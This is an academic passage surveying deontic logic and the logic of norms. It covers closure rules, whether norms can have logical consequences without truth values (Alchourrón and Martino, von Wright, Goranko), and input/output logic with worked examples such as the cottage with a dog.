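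Sometimes the premises show that there is a conflict without showing where. Suppose landlords must fit an alarm and a sprinkler, but may leave out one of them, and the premises don't specify which. Landlords must also either fit neither or arrange an inspection. Beirlaen and Straßer offer two versions of their logic, which differ on whether the inspection is obligatory. LNPᵐ assumes that there are as few abnormalities as possible, so the conflict affects only one of the two devices. Whichever it is, the duty to fit the other stands, so fitting neither is not an option and an inspection is obligatory. LNPʳ is more cautious, treating the rules about both devices as unreliable, and does not draw this conclusion.

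If the premises imply no abnormality, both versions have exactly the same consequences as SDL. Alchourrón and Bulygin had observed something similar about their own logic, which agrees with SDL when a code is consistent and complete. SDL is therefore a reasonable logic for reports about such codes.

Real codes have more gaps than conflicts. Conflicts are mistakes, and it makes sense to assume that a legislature has not made one, but gaps are not always mistakes. The park code does not mention knitting, whistling or reading, and nobody expects it to. Yet both adaptive logics let us infer that a norm permits whistling from the premise that no norm forbids it, unless another premise reveals the gap. For most acts and most codes, this conclusion is false. It would be better to assume by default only that there are no conflicts, and to leave gaps to a closure rule if the code has one.

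### Whatever is not permitted is forbidden

The Polish philosopher Jan Woleński distinguished two closure rules. Under "British legalism", whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Under "German legalism", whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Barbosa and Schang call these the rules of common law and civil law, though the labels are rough, since the criminal codes of continental Europe also follow the permissive rule. The two rules are equivalent in SDL and any other logic with a classical "not", including LNP, where NC amounts to ¬PA → O∼A, even though a person's freedom seems to depend a great deal on which rule applies. Both formulas mean only that every act is permitted or forbidden, so neither determines which of the two an unregulated act is.

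Separating the rules requires distinguishing what the sources of law have promulgated from what a legal system permits or prohibits as a result. Barbosa and Schang's four-valued logic makes this distinction. The value of a sentence φ depends on whether the sources have promulgated φ, ¬φ, both or neither. Each legal system then maps that value to a permission or a prohibition.

| The sources have promulgated | Common law | Civil law |
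|---|---|---|
| both φ and ¬φ | φ is permitted | φ is forbidden |
| only φ | φ is permitted | φ is permitted |
| only ¬φ | φ is forbidden | φ is forbidden |
| neither | φ is permitted | φ is forbidden |

The table represents the difference between the two systems better than SDL can. But Barbosa and Schang also want each system to validate its own closure rule and not the other's. In both systems φ is forbidden exactly when it is not permitted, so with an ordinary "not" both rules hold in both systems. The logic separates the rules only by giving "φ is not permitted" the same values as "¬φ is permitted". In common law an unregulated act then counts as both permitted and not permitted, which is hard to make sense of.

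The civil-law system has a worse problem. If the sources don't mention cycling, they have promulgated neither "people cycle" nor "people do not cycle". By the bottom row of the table, people must not cycle and must not refrain from cycling. Any rule that forbids whatever is not permitted has this effect if it applies to omissions as well as acts. Woleński meant the rule more narrowly, for the powers of official bodies. His example is a committee with legal permission to dissolve itself before its term ends. A committee without that permission may not dissolve itself early, but nobody would say it also needs permission to continue existing.

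The four values also cannot represent a simple permission. If the sources have promulgated only φ, then φ is permitted and ¬φ is forbidden in both systems. So if a sign allowing smoking in the lift counts as a promulgation of "people smoke", it obliges everyone in the lift to smoke. LNP avoids this because it has separate operators for what a norm obliges and what it permits.

### Which norms exist?

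All these logics face an objection that depends on what it takes for a norm to exist. Åqvist says that a norm-proposition may simply state the empirical fact that an authority has issued a certain norm. Suppose that a council has issued only one bylaw, "Visitors must keep dogs on a lead and pick up their litter." If only explicit norms count, there is no norm requiring visitors to pick up their litter, because the council did not issue that norm separately. NO(p ∧ q) then does not imply NOp. Hardly any principle about O or P holds, and Jørgensen's inference fails as well, since nobody has issued a norm about this particular promise. The inferences that remain valid are those that hold for any report, such as "Either the council or the county banned it; the county didn't; so the council did."

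Åqvist's official reading of N is broader: "it follows from what x accepts". This makes the principles valid, but leaves open which logic determines what follows. Alchourrón and Bulygin choose SDL, and in Åqvist's models Op has a truth value at every world even without N in front of it. So their logic of norm-propositions contains a logic of norms, and treats norms as true or false. LNP has no separate logic of norms, but it assumes principles about which norms a code implies, and these need defending just as much. The same park code makes cycling compulsory in one logic and not in the other, and the text of the code doesn't determine which is right.

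How serious this is depends on what norms are. Guastini notes that the hyletic and expressive conceptions, which Alchourrón and Bulygin contrasted in 1981, have different implications for logic. On the hyletic conception, norms are meanings and can stand in logical relations, so its supporters can accept that there is a logic of norms and try to explain how it works without truth. There can be no such logic if norms are essentially commands, as the expressive conception holds. Ordering someone to pack and leave is one act, and it does not imply a second act of ordering them to pack. An act of commanding also has no negation, because one can only fail to command something or command the opposite.

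The expressive conception can still allow for obligations beyond the explicit norms. The content of a command is an ordinary proposition, such as "visitors keep dogs on a lead and pick up their litter", which implies that visitors pick up their litter. One can therefore define the obligations in a code as whatever follows, by textbook logic, from the propositions that the authority has commanded to be true. Under this definition, "The code requires visitors to pick up their litter" is true without any norm having to follow from another.

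This answers the objection well for obligations, although conflicting commands again imply everything unless one weakens the logic of the contents, as LNP does. Permissions are harder because a code can permit cycling and also permit not cycling, so adding these contents together would produce a contradiction. Instead, one has to combine each permission with the commands separately. LNP follows this pattern, since Op and Pq imply P(p ∧ q), but Pp and Pq do not.

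If norms are essentially commands, it is also unclear what kind of act a permission is. Critics have argued that the expressive conception, as Alchourrón and Bulygin presented it, cannot account for strong permission. If permitting something only means lifting a prohibition, a statute that permits cycling where nobody has forbidden it does nothing. On Raz's more promising view, as Barbosa and Schang report it, an explicit permission can cancel an existing legal reason against an act, or cancel possible reasons in advance. The national statute that permits cycling in parks would then do something even before any town had banned cycling, because it would stop a later ban from taking effect.

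Visitors have a reason to care about what follows from the content of a bylaw that imposes an obligation, because a visitor who leaves litter behind has violated the bylaw that the council actually issued. No similar reason supports inferring one permission from another, because nobody can violate a permission.

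## Can one norm follow from another if neither is true?

A judge who sends a thief to prison issues a new norm. Bulygin argued that the judge has to derive it from other norms, because a statement about which norms exist cannot justify it. If so, law needs more than a logic of norm-propositions, which are statements of that kind. Zuleta (2006), in *Lógica deóntica y verdad*, quotes this argument and a related one from Alchourrón, that general laws would regulate nobody's conduct if we could not deduce from them what each person must do. Judges do more than deduce, since a statute that allows up to eight years in prison does not imply a sentence of five. But if any part of the judge's reasoning is a deduction from norms, "follows from" needs a meaning that does not depend on norms being true.

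### Obedience in place of truth

The oldest proposal uses the logic of statements. Every order has a parallel statement, which describes what happens if people obey it. The parallel statement for "Close the door" is "You close the door". On Dubislav's view, one order follows from another when its parallel statement follows from the other's.

In 1939 the American philosophers Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey developed a similar idea formally in *On the Logic of Imperatives*. They distinguished directives, which indicate who is to act ("Henry, don't forget to stop at the grocery!"), from fiats, which do not ("Let there be light!"). Their logic uses satisfaction in place of truth. A fiat is satisfied when what it calls for is the case, and one order follows from a second if nobody can satisfy the second without also satisfying the first.

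Write !p for "make it the case that p". Ross's inference about the letter takes three steps:

1. If !p is satisfied, p is true.
2. If p is true, p ∨ q is true.
3. If p ∨ q is true, !(p ∨ q) is satisfied.

If one order follows from another whenever obeying the second also means obeying the first, then "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter", as Ross objected. People who ask what follows from an order usually want to know what else they have to do, not which other orders they would happen to obey. Ross therefore distinguished a logic of satisfaction from a logic of validity, which would deal with the orders that are in force.

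Arguments that mix statements and orders are a bigger problem for this test. Jørgensen's inference has a statement among its premises, so the test has to treat true statements and satisfied orders alike. But "The door is closed" is true exactly when "Close the door" is satisfied, so each follows from the other. *A Lewisian taxonomy for deontic logic* lists Hofstadter and McKinsey's theory among several that failed because of problems like those in Mally's logic, where "it ought to be that p" was equivalent to p.

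Conditional orders are also a problem for the theory. "If it rains, take an umbrella" and "If you don't take an umbrella, see to it that it doesn't rain" have logically equivalent parallel statements, so each order follows from the other, even though only the first makes sense. The theory also can't account for permissions, because nobody can obey or disobey a permission.

Rose Rand, a member of the Vienna Circle, published an article with a more liberal view in the same year. In its English version, *Logic of demand sentences*, Rand (1962) says that logic can cover demands, wishes, requests and questions as well as statements, as long as they make sense. Rand adds that there might be several logics, each with its own rules. If so, a logic of norms need not start from a substitute for truth.

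### Consequence as a starting point

Alchourrón and the legal philosopher Antonio Martino took this course in "Logic without Truth" (1990). They called it a "philosophical prejudice" that logic must define consequence by means of truth, and treated consequence as a primitive notion, which axioms describe but nothing defines. They took the axioms from Tarski. If X is a set of sentences and Cn(X) is the set of its consequences, then:

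- Inclusion: every sentence in X is also in Cn(X).
- Idempotence: the consequences of Cn(X) are already in Cn(X).
- Monotony: adding sentences to X never removes anything from Cn(X).

None of these three properties is defined in terms of truth. Truth preservation and derivability by fixed rules both have all three, so Alchourrón regarded both as special cases of a more general relation.

The axioms are very weak, however. They hold both if a set of norms has no consequences except its own members and if every norm follows from every other. Deciding whether "Keep this promise" follows from "Keep your promises" requires rules for particular words.

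Alchourrón and Martino relied on an idea that Belnap had defended in 1962, that a word like "and" gets its meaning from its rules of inference. An introduction rule leads from A and B to A ∧ B, and an elimination rule leads from A ∧ B to A and to B. Prior had ridiculed this idea by inventing the connective "tonk", whose introduction rule leads from A to "A tonk B" and whose elimination rule leads from "A tonk B" to B. Together, these rules let us infer anything from anything. Belnap replied that we add a new word to an existing "context of deducibility", and that its rules must not create new inferences between sentences that do not contain it, as the rules for "tonk" do.

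Alchourrón and Martino wanted to give the meaning of "obligatory" in the same way. Write A ⊢ B for "B is derivable from A". Their rule for O is:

If A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ B, then OA₁, …, OAₙ ⊢ OB.

In other words, whatever follows from the contents of some obligations is also obligatory. The axiom K of standard deontic logic (SDL) is then a theorem:

1. p → q, p ⊢ q, by modus ponens
2. O(p → q), Op ⊢ Oq, from 1 by the rule for O
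3. O(p → q) ⊢ Op → Oq, from 2 by the introduction rule for →
4. ⊢ O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), from 3 by the same rule

With no premises, the rule for O becomes necessitation. Deriving D requires letting the rule apply when the right-hand side is empty, which means that the formulas on the left are jointly inconsistent. Then p, ¬p ⊢ gives Op, O¬p ⊢, and so Op ⊢ ¬O¬p.

These proofs don't require Op to be true or false. But p ⊢ p ∨ q gives Op ⊢ O(p ∨ q) in a single step, so Ross's inference is still valid. Giving up truth has changed the logic's justification but not which inferences it allows.

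### What the rule for O leaves out

Zuleta objects that the rule for O ("obligatory") is not an introduction rule. The rule for "and" leads from sentences without "and" to a sentence with it, but the rule for O yields an obligation only if the premises include an obligation, or if the conclusion is the obligation to make a logical truth true. A real introduction rule would derive obligations from facts, which Hume's ban on inferring "ought" from "is" rules out. So one cannot simply apply Belnap's account of the connectives to O.

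This seems right. Suppose OA means "Ann believes that A", where Ann is a perfect logician. Every rule above still holds, because Ann believes whatever follows from her beliefs and never believes a contradiction. So the rules cannot be what makes O mean "it is obligatory that".

Zuleta also denies that Alchourrón and Martino derived SDL, as they claimed. Their general rules are those of intuitionistic logic, which allows at most one formula to the right of ⊢. Excluded middle is not provable in that logic, so Op ∨ ¬Op, a theorem of SDL, is missing. The restriction is there for a reason. If several formulas could stand on the right, where they count as alternatives, and the rule for O applied to all of them, we could argue as follows:

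1. p ⊢ p
2. ⊢ p, ¬p, from 1 by the introduction rule for ¬
3. ⊢ Op, O¬p, from 2 by the rule for O
4. ⊢ Op ∨ O¬p, from 3 by the introduction rule for ∨

Every act would then be obligatory or forbidden, and nothing would be optional.

This defect is easy to repair by allowing several formulas on the right in general but applying the rule for O only when there is at most one. Line 3 then no longer follows from line 2, and Op ∨ ¬Op becomes provable in the same way as p ∨ ¬p. It is also unclear whether a logic of norms should include Op ∨ ¬Op. In his 1963 chapter *Deontic Logic*, von Wright remarked that negation in prescriptive language resembles intuitionistic negation, because a norm and its negation can both be missing. Alchourrón and Martino could therefore have presented the missing theorem as an advantage, but their restriction also removes excluded middle for ordinary statements, to which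 von Wright's reason does not apply.

Zuleta's remaining objection is that we cannot tell which formula expresses which norm. We usually match formulas to sentences by comparing their truth conditions, but we cannot do this if norms have no truth value. According to Zuleta, we cannot compare their consequences instead, because we need the formula to find out what follows from the sentence. That claim is too strong, because people can tell that Jørgensen's inference is good without formalising it, and a formula that made it invalid would be a bad translation. But judging formulas this way also counts against Alchourrón and Martino, because most people do not accept Ross's inference.

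Zuleta's own answer is that Jørgensen's dilemma is a pseudo-problem. Consequence is truth preservation in all admissible interpretations, so it is enough that some of these interpretations assign truth values to norms, even if norms don't actually have any. The ideal worlds of SDL provide such interpretations. Zuleta supports this with a remark by Alchourrón and Martino themselves. Other writers had replaced the truth of norms with "validity", and called a norm valid if people really have the duty it imposes. Alchourrón and Martino replied that this is truth under another name, since "Ann ought to pay" is valid in this sense if and only if Ann ought to pay. Zuleta argues that if being binding is the same as being true, then it makes sense to ask whether a norm is true, because it clearly makes sense to ask whether it is binding.

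But SDL evaluates the sentence "It is obligatory that Ann pays" at its worlds, and someone who denies that orders are true or false can agree that this sentence is true or false. The interpretation assigns nothing to the order "Pay!" itself. One could stipulate that the order has the same value as the sentence, but then one order follows from another only because one statement about obligation follows from another.

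### Do newer proof theories help?

The idea that rules give words their meaning has grown into a field called proof-theoretic semantics. *A Proof-Theoretic Semantic Analysis of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) explains that the field rests on the view that a theory of meaning can be purely inferential. In one common version, a "base" replaces the interpretation. A base is a set of inference rules for atoms, such as a rule that leads from "it is raining" to "the street is wet". These rules contain no connectives. In *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026) use bases to build a theory of information in which inferability replaces truth.

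The method also works for modal logic. *Base-extension Semantics for S5 Modal Logic* (2024) describes how, for several systems including K, a relation between bases can play the role that accessibility between worlds plays in the usual models. So Alchourrón and Martino were right that one can study consequence rigorously without starting from truth, even for sentences with a box.

Their account of "obligatory" improves less. The meaning of the box now depends on which bases are related to which, much as it used to depend on which worlds are ideal. *Base-extension Semantics for Modal Logic* (2024) notes that its proofs for the modal axioms closely resemble those for possible worlds. A logic of obligation would still need an explanation of what makes a base ideal.

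Proof theorists have also become stricter about what counts as a good rule. Barroso-Nascimento, Osório and Pimentel (2025), in *Bilateralism with incompatible proofs and refutations*, require each rule to deal with only one connective, and prove that one can remove every detour in which a proof introduces a connective only to eliminate it. The rule for O meets the one-connective requirement, since O is the only operator it mentions. But, as Zuleta objected, it does not separate introducing O from eliminating it.

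A more promising use of proof theory is to treat norms as extra rules of inference instead of formulas. Piazza and Sabatini (2025) do this in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, and their approach is somewhat similar to input/output logic. In one of their examples, the norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, becomes a rule that leads from "he prays" and "he is male" to "he wears tefillin". Each line of a proof also records what must and must not follow from the premises, so a second version of the rule can add "unless it is night-time".

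Treating norms as inference rules suits the view that norms are not truth-apt, because an inference rule is neither true nor false. Jørgensen's inference becomes the application of the rule "Keep your promises" to a case. The drawback is that the conclusion "he wears tefillin" lacks the word "ought", even though it means that he ought to wear them, not that he does. Piazza and Sabatini also use rules for generalisations such as "Dogs bark", where the conclusions are beliefs. The logic therefore does not explain the difference between a duty and an expectation, which lies in how we use the rule.

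### What no reasonable authority would order

Von Wright claimed in 1957 that logic "has a wider reach than truth", and spent more than thirty years trying to justify this. By 1963 he saw clearly what that would require. In *Deontic Logic* he argues that there is no logic in a field where everything is possible, so norms can have a logic only if some norms cannot exist together.

It is hard to find two norms that cannot both exist. If one person orders you to open a window and another orders you to leave it shut, you cannot obey both, but both orders exist. Von Wright called this a conflict of wills. He compared one person giving both orders to someone punishing a child both for doing something and for not doing it. We would call such behaviour irrational or even mad, but it is not obviously impossible.

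Orders can also be pointless without conflicting. If somebody tells you to open a window whenever it is shut and to shut it whenever it is open, you can obey each order when it applies, but you will never finish. Von Wright called such orders "Sisyphos-orders" and considered them cruel but consistent.

In the 1980s von Wright gave up the search for norms that cannot coexist. *G. H. von Wright y la lógica sin verdad* (González Lagier and Navarro 2016) traces the changes in his view. In 1983 he denied that there are logical relations between norms, and in 1985 he described deontic logic as a study of the conditions that rational norm-giving must satisfy. For example, a reasonable legislature makes sure that people can fulfil all their obligations together, and that they can use their permissions without violating an obligation. A legislature that fails to do this acts unreasonably, but its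 conflicting norms still exist.

Alchourrón and Martino's article then prompted him to write "Logic without Truth?", which he drafted in 1988 and 1989 and which later appeared in Spanish as *¿Lógica sin verdad?* (2016). In it he conceded that the relations he had based on rationality are genuine logical relations. According to González Lagier and Navarro, he objected in an early version that a purely abstract notion of consequence is not enough, and that any account of consequence needs support from the way people actually reason. He removed this passage, but he still tries to provide that support in the essay.

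Its central idea is that B follows from A when we have to reject the combination of A with the negation of B. We reject "Russell was a bachelor" because we know that he was married, but we reject "Russell was a married bachelor" without knowing anything about him, because it is "contrary to reason". Von Wright thinks that we call such combinations contradictory because we reject them, and that logicians usually get this order of explanation backwards.

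Norms cannot be contrary to the truth, but they can be contrary to reason. Consider his argument that obligation implies permission, with a window as the example:

1. The negation of "The window must stay shut" is "The window may be opened".
2. An authority that issued both "The window must be opened" and "The window must stay shut" would be acting as if it wanted the impossible, and no measures could achieve it. So we reject the combination.
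3. Therefore "The window may be opened" follows from "The window must be opened".

This does not mean that somebody has issued the permission. If norms exist only when an authority has put them into words, the order can exist without the permission.

Step 2 of the argument depends on truth, since we reject the pair of orders only because the window cannot be both open and shut. Von Wright illustrates this with the tale of a king who ordered Kraka to visit him both dressed and undressed, and she came wrapped in a fishing net. If we accept that she was both, we have no reason to reject the king's order, and obligation no longer implies permission. So von Wright was inclined to think that consequence holds primarily between sentences that can be true or false, and only secondarily between norms.

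The definition also gives Ross's inference a harmless meaning. By step 1's account of negation, the negation of "Post the letter or burn it" is "You may do neither". No reasonable authority would give this permission while ordering you to post the letter, so "Post the letter or burn it" follows from the order. The inference means only that someone who orders you to post a letter cannot reasonably permit you to neither post it nor burn it.

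Von Wright also requires that, for B to follow from A, A and the negation of B must be inconsistent for some reason other than an inconsistency in A itself. The combination of p, ¬p and ¬q is inconsistent only because p and ¬p already are, so q does not follow from p and ¬p. On this definition, a king who gives two incompatible orders has not thereby ordered everything else.

This is the most convincing of the accounts that do without truth values, because it explains why anyone should care whether one norm follows from another. But it fits a single authority much better than a legal system. Parliament might require what a town council forbids without either being unreasonable. Von Wright would say that no reasonable code contains both norms, but a real code may have no single author to accuse of wanting the impossible.

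In "Is There a Logic of Norms?" (1991), von Wright again answered yes and appealed to rational norm-giving. Goranko quotes a 1999 footnote in which von Wright says he has "gone full circle" to his original position but still thinks the journey was worth making.

### Pippi buys beer

Goranko doubts that one sort of formula is enough, so his language has three sorts of expression, for actions, norms and propositions. An operator such as "permitted" applies to an action and produces a norm. If N is a norm, InForce(N) is the proposition that N is currently in force. Perform(a, α) is the proposition that agent a performs the action α, and Legal(a, α) is the proposition that it is legal for a to do so.

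His example, in slightly simplified notation, is about Pippi, who is 21. The symbol β stands for buying beer from the liquor store, and o for being over 20.

| Line | Formula | Meaning | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perform(Pippi, β) | Pippi is buying beer | proposition |
| 2 | Perm(o, β) | Anyone over 20 may buy beer | norm |
| 3 | o(Pippi) | Pippi is over 20 | proposition |
| 4 | Perm(Pippi, β) | Pippi may buy beer | norm, from 2 and 3 |
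| 5 | Legal(Pippi, β) | Pippi's buying beer is legal | proposition, from 4 |

Taken literally, neither inference preserves truth, because only lines 1, 3 and 5 can be true or false. The step to line 4 derives a norm from a norm and a fact, and the step to line 5 derives a proposition from a norm. The proof doesn't use line 1, though an earlier version of Goranko's rule for "legal" also requires that the agent perform the action.

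In the rules, however, Goranko uses N as shorthand for InForce(N). When the shorthand is written out, every line is a proposition, and we can ask whether the steps preserve truth. In his models, each state of the world has a label listing which actions are obligatory, permitted and forbidden for each agent. The general permission in line 2 is in force if β is on the list of permitted actions for every agent over 20. So if lines 2 and 3 are true, β is on Pippi's list and line 4 is true, which means that this step preserves truth. The step to line 5 probably does too, but Goranko leaves the exact conditions for "legal" open, so we cannot yet prove it.

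One useful distinction in Goranko's language is between a norm being in force and someone complying with it, so Pippi can comply with a norm that is not in force. Hofstadter and McKinsey's test deals only with compliance, so it could not establish what people have to do. But in Goranko's language, an ordinary truth-preserving inference about which norms are in force justifies the step from one norm to another, so norms can appear in proofs without a new kind of consequence.

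The lists are part of the model, and this has odd results. Nothing can be both permitted and forbidden for the same agent in the same state, so the models leave out such conflicts, as Goranko acknowledges. A general norm is in force whenever the lists of all the agents it covers agree with it, so a norm that covers nobody is always in force. In a town where everyone is under 20, "Anyone over 20 must buy beer" would be in force even if no authority had ever issued it.

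## How does input/output logic derive obligations from norms?

In Goranko's models, lists of obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions determine which norms are in force. It seems more natural to start with the norms and derive obligations from them. Standard deontic logic (SDL) does not do this either. As Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) point out in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, it represents the obligations and permissions that hold in a situation, but not the norms they come from.

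### Makinson's problem

In 1999 Makinson called for rebuilding deontic logic on the premise that norms have no truth values. The task, in words quoted by van der Torre and Hansen, was to "explain how deontic logic is possible on a positivistic philosophy of norms", which he called a fundamental problem of the subject.

Unconditional norms are easy to handle, because one can again count as obligatory whatever follows from the contents of the orders. Van der Torre and Hansen note that if the set I of these contents is consistent, the resulting logic of O is SDL. One can therefore get all of SDL without giving orders truth values or assuming that some worlds are ideal. Under a stricter definition, where Op is true only if p itself is in I, O has no logical laws of its own.

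Conditional norms are harder. Turning "If you have a dog, put up a sign" into the proposition "if you have a dog, you put up a sign" and adding it to I gives O(d → s), which would also follow from a plain ban on dogs. Makinson and the computer scientist Leendert van der Torre published a different solution in *Input/output logics* (2000) and extended it to violations and permissions over the next three years.

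### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, represent a conditional norm as an ordered pair (a, x). The body, a, describes a situation, and the head, x, describes what the norm requires there. Both are ordinary formulas that can be true or false. The pair itself is not a formula, so one cannot negate it or join it to another pair with "or". An unconditional norm has the form (⊤, x), where ⊤ is a tautology, and a code is a set G of pairs. Logic only prepares the information that goes into the code and unpacks what comes out.

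The simplest way to do this is "simple-minded output":

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here A is a set of formulas describing the facts, and Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in textbook logic. G(Cn(A)) is the set of heads of the norms whose bodies are in Cn(A). The outer Cn adds everything that follows from those heads.

Suppose a conference requires speakers to register, journalists to register, and anyone who registers to show identification. These three norms are the pairs (s, r), (j, r) and (r, i). If Ann is a speaker, the input is s and only the first norm applies, so the output is r and its consequences. The output does not include i, because Ann has not registered yet. If we know only that Ann is a speaker or a journalist, neither s nor j follows from the input, so there is no duty to register, although Ann would have to register in either case.

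Three stronger operations deal with these limitations. A set of formulas is called complete if it contains every formula, or if it is consistent and adding any other formula would make it inconsistent.

- Basic output: out₂(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}
- Reusable output: out₃(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ G(B)}
- Basic reusable output: out₄(G, A) = ⋂{Cn(G(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ G(V), V complete}

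With out₂, we consider every complete case that fits the facts and keep only the outputs that all of them share. With out₃, we feed outputs back in as inputs until no further norm applies. The fourth operation combines the two.

| Operation | Ann is a speaker | Ann is a speaker or a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| out₁ | register | only tautologies |
| out₂ | register | register |
| out₃ | register, show identification | only tautologies |
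| out₄ | register, show identification | register, show identification |

Rules that derive pairs from pairs give the same results:

- SI (strengthening the input): from (a, x) to (b, x), if a follows from b
- AND: from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y)
- WO (weakening the output): from (a, x) to (a, y), if y follows from x
- OR: from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x)
- CT (cumulative transitivity): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y)

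The rules SI, AND and WO correspond to out₁. Adding OR gives out₂, adding CT gives out₃, and adding both gives out₄. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015) state in *Input/output logic* that, if we count (⊤, ⊤) as given, (a, x) is derivable from G by the rules for an operation if and only if x is in that operation's output for a. Ross's inference remains valid because WO leads from (⊤, p) to (⊤, p ∨ q) in one step.

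Combining OR with CT produces an odd result that van der Torre and Hansen call "ghostly contraposition". Take the norms "If it rains, take an umbrella" and "If it doesn't rain, take sunglasses", and suppose we know only that you are not taking sunglasses. Then out₄ requires you to take an umbrella, although we know nothing about the weather. This happens because the only consistent cases that count for out₄ are those where you comply with the norms. In a dry case you would be taking sunglasses, so only the rainy cases remain. Van der Torre and Hansen conclude that we have to choose between reasoning by cases and reusing outputs.

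Either choice has a drawback. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2026) considers a code on which anyone who parks ought to get a ticket or a fine, anyone who gets a ticket ought to pay it, and anyone who gets a fine ought to pay it. It seems to follow that anyone who parks ought to pay, but only out₄ derives this.

### Why facts are not obligations

In textbook logic, every formula follows from itself. None of the four operations has this feature, because the fact that a cottage has a dog does not imply that it ought to have one. In Bengt Hansson's semantics for conditional obligation, by contrast, O(d/d) is true whenever d is possible.

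We could carry inputs over into outputs by adding the pair (a, a) for every formula a. Makinson and van der Torre call this "throughput". In any system with the rule OR, it turns norms into ordinary conditionals. Suppose that (a, x) is in G:

1. (a, a → x), from (a, x) by WO
2. (¬a, ¬a), by throughput
3. (¬a, a → x), from 2 by WO
4. (⊤, a → x), from 1 and 3 by OR

By SI, a → x is then in the output whatever the input is. The input is in the output too, and by AND and WO so is everything that follows from the two together. Nothing else can be in the output, because all the rules are valid in textbook logic if we read each pair (a, x) as a → x. If m(G) is the set of these conditionals and the plus sign stands for throughput, the result is

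out₄⁺(G, A) = Cn(m(G) ∪ A).

This is just textbook consequence. The proof does not use CT, so out₂ collapses in the same way.

The collapse would bring back two old problems. Steen illustrates the first with the norm (⊤, ¬k), "do not kill anyone". If someone has killed, the input k contradicts ¬k, so with throughput everything follows. Without throughput, the output is only ¬k and its consequences. The second problem also arose in Hofstadter and McKinsey's theory. With throughput, "If it rains, take an umbrella" has the same force as "If you don't take an umbrella, see to it that it doesn't rain". Without throughput, the norm does not apply to people who have no umbrella unless it is raining.

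### The cottage with a dog

A harder test is what people ought to do once they have violated a norm. Makinson and van der Torre adapt an example from Prakken and Sergot. The rules for a cottage forbid both fences and dogs, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway must put up a fence and a warning sign. With d, f and w for the dog, the fence and the sign,

G = {(⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), (d, f ∧ w)}.

Suppose that the cottage has a dog. Both bodies follow from the input d, so both norms apply:

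out₁(G, d) = Cn({¬(f ∨ d), f ∧ w})

The first head implies that there is no fence, and the second implies that there is one. The output is therefore inconsistent and contains every formula. According to out₁, the owner ought to have a fence, ought not to have one, and ought to do anything else that a formula can express, such as burn down the town hall.

Reusing outputs makes the problem worse. If you violate a norm that applies to you, out₃ combines the norm's head with the fact that you have not complied. These contradict each other, and a contradiction entails the body of every norm, so every norm in the code applies to you. For example, someone who goes out without sunglasses on a dry day would also have to take an umbrella.

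One response is to drop SI, so that the general ban no longer applies automatically to a cottage with a dog. But without SI, a norm about dogs might not apply to brown dogs. Makinson and van der Torre consider dropping SI too crude, because it does not explain when strengthening the input is justified. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* replaces SI in simple-minded output with a weaker rule.

Makinson and van der Torre instead borrow a technique from the logic of belief change, and set aside as few norms as possible. They look for subsets of G whose output is consistent with the input, and keep the maximal ones, to which one cannot add another norm from G without losing consistency. For the cottage there are four subsets to check:

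| Norms kept | Output | Consistent with the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | every formula | no |
| (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)) | no fence and no dog | no |
| (d, f ∧ w) | a fence and a sign | yes |
| Neither | only tautologies | yes |

The third subset is the only maximal one, so the owner ought to have a fence and a sign, which is the right answer. The same method also solves Chisholm's puzzle correctly, concluding that Jones, who stays at home, ought not to say he is coming. It can also deal with repeated violations. Hansen and van der Torre (2008), in *The Input/Output Logic Framework*, take a code that requires people not to break promises, to apologise if they do, and to be ashamed if they break a promise and don't apologise. For someone who has broken a promise and not apologised, only the duty to be ashamed remains.

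### One ban or two?

"No fence or dog" seems to mean the same as "No fence; no dog", so Makinson and van der Torre replace the first norm with (⊤, ¬f) and (⊤, ¬d). Without the consistency requirement this makes no difference, since each version can be derived from the other using AND and WO. When consistency is required, the ban on dogs must be dropped because it conflicts with the input. The ban on fences is consistent with the input but conflicts with the norm for dog owners, so there are now two maximal subsets, {(⊤, ¬f)} and {(d, f ∧ w)}. Under the first, the owner ought to have no fence, and under the second, a fence and a sign.

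When there are several maximal subsets, a "credulous" reasoner accepts whatever is in any of their outputs, and a "sceptical" one accepts only what is in all of them. Here the credulous reasoner accepts both a duty to have a fence and a duty not to have one. The sceptical reasoner accepts only that if there is a fence, there ought to be a sign. If we split the second norm too, into (d, f) and (d, w), the duty to put up a sign is in both outputs, so the sceptical reasoner accepts it as well.

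| Version of the code | Outputs of the maximal subsets | Sceptical answer |
|---|---|---|
| As written | fence and sign | fence and sign |
| First norm split | no fence; fence and sign | a sign if there is a fence |
| Both norms split | no fence but a sign; fence and sign | a sign |

Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this dependence on wording is a virtue or a vice. It would be a virtue if the wording showed which duties belong together, but legislators often put duties in one sentence just to save space, and the results can be absurd. For example, if the bylaw "Visitors must keep dogs on a lead and pick up their litter" is a single norm, a visitor who lets a dog off the lead makes the whole norm inconsistent with the facts, and so no longer has to pick up litter.

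Splitting every norm into its smallest parts first would avoid this. Makinson and van der Torre say that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Splitting is clearly right for the bylaw, since violating one duty should not release anyone from another. But it gives a worse answer for the cottage, where the norm for dog owners is surely meant to replace the ban on fences. Getting both cases right requires knowing that the norm for dog owners is an exception to the ban, and a set of pairs does not contain this information.

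We must also decide what the output should be consistent with. Suppose the second norm requires only a sign. Then the full output for d is that there ought to be no fence, no dog, and a sign. This output is consistent, but it conflicts with the fact that there is a dog. If the owner can still give the dog away, the full output is sensible advice. If not, it makes more sense to require consistency with the input and ask what else the owner should do. In either case the violated norm stays in G, so we can still derive from the whole code that there ought to be no dog. This is an advantage over the dyadic logics, where an "ought" that compares only the worlds still open to Jones can't express his neighbours' complaint.

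### Permissions for citizens and legislators

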